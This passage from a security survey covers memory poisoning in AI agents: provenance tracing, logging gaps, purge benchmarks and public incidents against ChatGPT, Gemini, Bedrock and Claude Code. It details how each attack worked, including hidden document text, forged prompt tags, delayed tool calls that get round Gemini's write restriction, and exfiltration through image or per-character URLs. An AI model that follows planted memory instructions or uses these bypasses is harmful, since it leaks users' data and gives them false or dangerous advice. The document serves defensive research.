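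Ahad and colleagues argue that this confusion is unavoidable if investigators examine only the model and its session logs. An agent with poisoned memory and a badly trained agent with clean memory could both put customer identifiers in a report, and their logs could be identical. However, in 59 of 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority for including the identifier. An investigator would then know which document to examine, but not that it was fake, because an agent following a genuine policy would reason in the same way.

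If a company blames the model and retrains it, the weights change but the planted document stays in the database and returns to the context in the next session. The effect doesn't wear off by itself either. In simulations of 20 sessions, the agents' safety score fell to 19.3% of its starting level by the fifth session and was the same at the twentieth.

Ahad and colleagues illustrate the cycle of retraining and relapse with an imagined company; they did not retrain any models. Retraining might make a model more suspicious of such documents, and models do differ in how readily they act on planted memories. But the document would remain in the store, where every other agent that uses the store, and any model that replaces the retrained one, could still read it.

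### Memory reads that leave no trace

Tracing also depends on knowing which entries the agent read. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied logs that record only the agent's tool calls. If the agent has to call a memory tool to get the attacker's address, that call must appear in the log before the message is sent, as it did in all 289 successful attacks of this kind that Leong examined. If the application pastes memory into the prompt, there is no call to record. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, a detector that looked for a memory read before a send flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent called a memory tool, and none of 57 when the application pasted memory into the prompt.

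Developers can close this gap by logging each retrieval as a separate event, whatever triggers it. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs, already has a format for this. The log should include the text of each retrieved entry as well as its identifier, because a system like Mem0 may rewrite the entry before an investigation.

Even a complete log can't serve as an alarm, because harmless agents also look things up in memory before sending email. In a test with 13 models, this pattern appeared in 24.7–57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms based on it would be correct. Leong has withdrawn earlier advice to use the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. In one test, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses.

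### Removing an entry and what came from it

Singh and Singhal (2026) tested the usual response to a security breach on agents with persistent memory. Patching the vulnerable component, changing the credentials and restarting the agent did not stop the unauthorised behaviour, because the restarted agent retrieved the same memory and acted on it again. The behaviour stopped only after they purged the memory. They argue that purging should be a required part of the response.

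To purge a bad entry, investigators first find it by tracing or counterfactual tests, then find everything derived from it. In the chain from Monday's invoice to Friday's payment, deleting note A leaves the account number in note B. Lin and colleagues warn that deleted material can also return from search indexes, copies, saved plans and cached data. If the memory system recorded derivations when the agent wrote each entry, investigators can look up the descendants. If it kept only session labels, they have to check every entry written after the agent read the bad one, which may be a large part of the memory. If it kept neither, they have to search by content and may miss a reworded copy.

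Deleting all the candidates would be safe but would also discard harmless memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) measured both effects of repair in cases where poisoning had succeeded. The repair removed the poisoned memory in 86.3% of cases and preserved the harmless memories in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, it removed the poisoned memory but lost harmless ones too.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test that penalises both kinds of failure. The test planted 30 bad entries in a memory store and scored each repair method as follows:

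score = harmonic mean of (share of bad entries removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to the entries' return

A method scores above zero only if it removes bad entries and keeps useful ones, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing. The methods that worked were provenance records, which identify the entries that came from a bad source, and rollback, which returns the store to an earlier state. Rollback also discards the good entries written after that state, and it requires knowing when the first bad entry arrived.

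No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory without also destroying good information. The merged note "pay Acme on Fridays, account 12345678" presents a similar problem, since deleting it also deletes the user's own choice of payment day. The tool described in *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a human reviewer, who could keep the day and delete the number.

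Relabelling is an alternative when an entry is useful but has the wrong level of trust. A note that Acme's invoice is due on Friday could stay in memory as an untrusted claim, as long as a monitor enforces the label. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a more gradual repair that lets suspect memories fade and reinforces harmless ones. But the agent may still send a payment to a false account number until that memory has faded.

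The last step is to check the repair by repeating the request that caused the harm, with a new search of the memory. When Gao and colleagues repeated requests with the planted entry taken out of the retrieved results, the attacker's intended response appeared in fewer than 3% of cases at every level of difficulty. They also deleted the entry from the store and ran the search again, which is a more realistic check because another copy may take the deleted entry's place in the results. The check should also include some ordinary requests, such as asking which day the user pays suppliers, to make sure the memory still holds the answers.

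## Incidents in deployed assistants and the controls now offered

Researchers have also attacked the memory of products that people use every day. Six public reports from 2024 to 2026 describe what an attacker could store, how it affected later sessions and how the vendor responded. In five of them, researchers staged the attack. In the sixth, Microsoft found real companies trying to plant content in assistants' memories. It counted the attempts but did not establish how many succeeded. The reports are good evidence of what these products allowed, but they don't show how often users were harmed.

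### ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024, about a month after ChatGPT gained a memory feature, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that text on a website could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the stronger attack that followed in June.

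In one attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, a user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document, and text there made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. In every later conversation, that instruction made ChatGPT load an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's address contained the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, so loading the image sent them to the attacker.

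Rehberger had reported the leak through images in April 2023, before the memory feature existed. That December, OpenAI added a check on image addresses, but only in the web version. Memory extended the leak from one conversation to all of them. OpenAI closed the leak in the macOS app in September 2024, but websites and documents could still write to memory, so an attacker who found another way to send data out could have reused the method.

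Google had put a restriction on writing. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while it processed untrusted data, and this seemed to include the tool for saving memories. In late 2024, Rehberger got round the restriction by delaying the call:

1. The user asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein.
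2. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add a condition to its summary. If the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini was to save certain facts about the user.
3. The summary ended by offering more information about Einstein.
4. The user accepted, and Gemini saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

When Rehberger later asked about the user's age, Gemini gave the false one. Google's restriction apparently applied only while Gemini was handling the document, so it lapsed at the user's next message, although the planted text was still in the conversation. Rehberger recommended asking the user for confirmation before saving any memory, and before any sensitive tool call once a conversation contains untrusted data. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, though its product team might still fix the problem. Techzine reports that Google had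 dealt with earlier attacks by limiting Gemini's ability to display links, and took no further steps against delayed tool calls. Like OpenAI, Google had blocked one way of sending data out but had not stopped untrusted content from planting instructions.

### Session summaries in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, uses a language model to summarise each session when it ends. The service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep these summaries for up to a year. In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a web page could insert text into these summaries.

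Researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon's default prompts. The user asked it to read a page about national parks that contained hidden text aimed at the model that summarizes the conversation. That model receives the conversation enclosed in a pair of tags. The hidden text included a forged closing tag, so the instructions after it appeared to come from the developer rather than the page. The model copied those instructions into its summary under the invented heading "validation goal". The user noticed nothing because the assistant's visible answer was normal.

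When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking. It also sent the details to the attacker by putting them into a web address on the attacker's server and fetching that address.

Unit 42 did not consider this a flaw in Bedrock and reported no change to the product. It demonstrated the attack with Amazon's optional protections off and did not measure a success rate. Amazon replied that the prompt-attack filter in Bedrock Guardrails provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that the filter and an optional check on user input can stop this particular attack, but gave no results with either switched on. Xie and colleagues found that other filters missed most attacks of this type, so Amazon's claim needs testing against attackers who know about the filter.

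### ZombieAgent

*ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, describes two restrictions that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT's memory by September 2025. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail). It also could not open a web address that an attacker had placed in memory.

The restriction on connectors worked in only one direction. A chat that had used Gmail could not then use memory, but a chat could read memory and then use Gmail. Radware's attack began with a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. Text in the file saved two rules to memory:

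- Whenever the user sends a message, read the attacker's email with a certain subject line and follow its instructions.
- Whenever the user shares sensitive information, save it to memory.

The email listed a separate web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the user's data by opening the matching addresses in order. An earlier safeguard stopped ChatGPT from altering links, but this attack worked with the links exactly as written. The ban on addresses from memory also failed, because the addresses came from the email and the memory only told ChatGPT to read it. In another demonstration, Radware changed a user's stored medical history and got ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

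Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware does not describe the fix. Memory can now draw on connected apps, so the separation between them has changed since then, at least for some users. OpenAI does not document what replaced it on its help page.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a button that opens an AI assistant with a request to summarise the page already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were adding a second request, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies sold security products. Free software lets website owners add such a button easily.

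The planted memory is meant to make the assistant favour the company in later answers. Microsoft gives the imagined example of a finance chief who clicks a button on a blog and, weeks later, receives a strong recommendation for that company's cloud service. Microsoft reports no real case in which a planted memory changed a decision. Success varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

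This method causes problems for any defence based on where text came from because, as in the MINJA attack, the planted text arrives as a user's message. Here the user is honest and clicked the button, but did not write the text and may never have read it. To label the memory correctly, the application would have to record that the text came from a link.

### Claude Code's notes files

Cisco attacked Claude Code by changing its notes files directly. A user asked the agent to set up a downloaded project, and agreed when it offered to install the project's required packages. During installation, one package ran a script that overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer. The script also added a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically, to insert text into the context with every prompt. It then changed the user's command-line settings to turn Claude Code's memory back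 on at each launch.

Cisco first stored a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it every time. When Cisco stored a different set of notes, the agent advised a user to keep a secret key in a source file that others could read, and gave no warning.

At the time, Claude Code loaded the start of MEMORY.md into its system prompt. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco considers this a significant improvement, but Zha and Wang's comparison of prompt positions suggests that the benefit may depend on where the memories went instead. Anthropic's manual places CLAUDE.md in a user message after the system prompt but does not document the position of MEMORY.md.

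Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user, and therefore any script running with the user's permissions, to change settings and memories. On this view, the user was responsible for checking the package. That is a common assumption in computer security, but it is harder to defend when the agent itself suggests installing the package. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April 2026 interview with a Cisco researcher, calls the attack MemoryTrap.

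### What vendors document

The table covers two assistants and two coding agents. It draws on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the Claude Code manual, and OpenAI's *Memories* documentation for Codex, its open-source coding agent. "Not documented" means that these pages do not mention a control, though the product may still have it.

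| | ChatGPT | Claude (chat and Cowork) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does memory show its origin? | Answers may list sources, but the list can be incomplete | Answers that refer to past chats link to them; not documented for saved topics | Notes record their type and time of writing; source not documented | Files include evidence from earlier sessions; source of each entry not documented |
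| Must the user approve a write? | Not documented | No, Claude saves on its own; a notice appears for sensitive topics | No, Claude saves on its own and displays a message | Codex updates memory in the background; approval not documented |
| Can the user inspect and delete entries? | Yes, but the summary may leave things out | Yes, topic by topic | Yes, as plain text files | The user can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits |
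| Does reading memory limit what the agent may do? | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

Deleting a conversation does not always delete what the assistant learned from it. A memory that ChatGPT saved separately can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and OpenAI tells users to remove the information from every place it appears. Claude's older memory dropped material from deleted conversations. In the version Anthropic introduced in August 2026, memories from deleted conversations stay until the user deletes them individually. If the user deleted the chat in which Claude read the Acme invoice, a note about Acme could remain. The note should not contain the account number, because Anthropic bars financial account numbers from Claude's memory, but it could still contain a false statement that Acme now sends its payment details from a new address.

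Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude's chat assistant now shares its memory with Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Something Cowork learns from a document can then affect an unrelated chat. In company accounts, Anthropic does not log members' edits to their memories, which would make an investigation harder.

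OpenAI offers two kinds of chat that limit what carries over to other chats. Temporary chats can read existing memories but never create or change them. Locked chats can use regular memory, but new messages in them do not personalise other chats. OpenAI presents both as privacy features, but a careful user could also open a suspicious document in a temporary chat to keep it out of memory. This protection ends if the user saves the chat, because it then becomes a regular chat that memory may use.

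Among these products, Codex has a documented setting, `disable_on_external_context`, that stops it from creating memories from any session that used outside content. Such content includes web searches and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. The setting closely resembles the defence Das and colleagues tested that blocks writes after an untrusted read, but it also prevents Codex from saving memories of what the user said before the search. *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) shows the setting as "false" in the configuration it describes. Whether a file in a downloaded project counts as outside content is not documented.

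Codex has also changed how it treats memory reads. Its memory tool used to run like any other MCP tool, so using it could mark a session as "polluted", which affected how Codex condensed and isolated the session's context (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI's Built-in MCPs Just Became First-Class Runtime Servers*). Since May 2026, Codex has classed memory as its own local state, and using the tool no longer marks the session as polluted.

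That is reasonable if the setting has been on from the start, because memory then contains nothing from sessions that used a web search or an MCP tool. If the setting is off, an entry may derive from a web page, and reading it leaves the session unmarked. Switching the setting on later would not fix this, since a new session could read an old entry and copy its content into a new entry. The former rule also had a gap, because Codex puts a summary of its memory into the system prompt without a tool call that could have set the mark.

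If a project's instructions point to a file outside the project, Claude Code asks the user before loading it, because somebody else may have written those instructions. It usually doesn't ask before loading files that the user's personal instructions point to, on the assumption that the user wrote those instructions. Cisco's script changed files in the user's home directory, so it isn't safe to assume that the user wrote everything there.

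According to Rehberger's 2025 report, Gemini shows a notice whenever it saves something, with a link to a page where users can see what it has stored. The notice did not prevent the false memories, and a user in the middle of a conversation about Einstein could easily have missed it. Microsoft lets Copilot users view saved memories, delete them individually or switch the feature off. It also says it filters known attacks and separates user instructions from external content, but its report does not explain whether that separation still applies after content has entered memory.

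### Advice from suppliers and security bodies

Zep, a company that sells a memory system for agents, gives developers the most specific advice. Its central rule, set out in *Memory security best practices*, is that memory can serve as evidence for a decision but can never authorise an action. An application should treat everything it retrieves as untrusted, including model-written summaries. It should keep retrieved text out of the system prompt and, where possible, return it as a tool result. Zep warns that tags and message roles do not make the text safe, so ordinary code must decide whether an action may go ahead.

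In the Acme example, the agent could use its note to work out which bill the user means. The application would then take the account number from an authenticated supplier register and check that the user has permission to pay. As with Louck's design, this protects the user only if nobody has copied the attacker's number into the register.

Zep also lets developers tag material with a source and a review status when they add it, and it copies these tags to the facts and summaries it derives from that material. An application could then reject any account number from an external source. But Zep does not copy tags from messages that the developer adds as part of a conversation thread. If the agent's reply repeats the invoice's account number and Zep extracts a fact from that reply, the fact has no source tag. The developer has to add the invoice separately to keep a record of its origin.

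Zep recommends filtering by source during the search, not afterwards. If a search returns ten entries and the application then discards eight from forbidden sources, permitted entries ranked just below the top ten never reach the agent. An attacker could exploit this by filling the memory with entries that the application will discard.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates the list to 9 December 2025. In OWASP's May 2026 article *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the entry argues that developers should protect memory, hooks and local settings as carefully as passwords. The article's main example is MemoryTrap. The co-lead took part in Cisco's research, so the article does not independently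 confirm Cisco's findings.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's guide to the OWASP entry, recommends checking content before storing it, separating different users' memories, giving each memory a trust score based on its origin, letting unverified memories fade, and having a person review risky uses. Karunanidhi's tests showed that a low trust score may not keep a false memory out of the search results, so scoring is weaker than a rule that blocks an action. Kiteworks's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* reports that in June 2026 OWASP released Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool that protects an agent's memory while the agent runs.

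MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, includes *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), which covers attempts to make lasting changes to an agent's behaviour through its context. The technique has separate entries for poisoning memory and for poisoning a conversation thread. Rehberger's attack on Gemini used both, since text in the conversation later produced the memory. MITRE's *Memory* notes that attackers can add memories because the feature is controlled through ordinary conversation. ATLAS gives investigators a common name for these attacks, which Microsoft uses in its report, but it does not set a rule for what an agent may do after reading a memory. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists the technique but has not yet linked it to the parts of a computer system that defenders would protect.

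RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or deleting memory that an agent no longer needs. Deleting memory shortens the time a planted entry can affect the agent. Encryption would not have stopped any of the six attacks if the application decrypted the entries before giving them to the model.

### How enforced labels would have changed these cases

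Most vendors responded by blocking one route through which data could leak or by moving memory to a less trusted position. A monitor that checks a label before each tool call would cover every tool on its list. In the 2024 attack on ChatGPT, the saved instruction came from a web page, so the monitor would have labelled it untrusted. If fetching an image counted as a sink, the monitor would have blocked the leak in every version of the app and covered other sinks that researchers had not yet exploited.

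In the Bedrock case, the summary would have inherited the web page's label and tainted every later session that loaded it. Under the four-rule policy, the travel assistant could not then have fetched any web page until someone removed the summary. Louck's rule would have blocked only the attacker's address, provided the monitor could trace that address to the summary.

In the ZombieAgent attack, ChatGPT read the attacker's email and leaked the data in the same session, so an ordinary taint rule within that session would have blocked the leak even if the memory had no label. The stored rule about sensitive information is a different problem because it made ChatGPT collect private data in its own memory. The monitor would also need a secrecy label to protect that data.

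Labels would have helped less where the harm was a bad answer. Gemini's false age, a recommendation for a company that planted its own praise, and Claude Code's advice about secret keys all reach the user as text, so there is no tool call to block. Showing the user where the information came from could still help, since a finance chief might discount a recommendation after learning that it came from a button on the supplier's blog. ChatGPT's list of sources comes close to showing this when the list is complete.

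Labels kept in the user's home directory would also have been vulnerable to MemoryTrap. A script with the user's rights could rewrite them as easily as it rewrote the notes, and could use a signing key stored there. Claude Code lets developers add a hook that checks each tool call before it runs. This is a natural place for a monitor, but Cisco's script also changed the user's hooks. An organisation would therefore have to keep the monitor and its labels where only administrators can change them.

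Letting users inspect memory takes less effort than any of these measures, but it only works if they recognise the false entry. The user in Rehberger's example could spot an age of 102, but someone looking through a list of suppliers is unlikely to notice one wrong account number.
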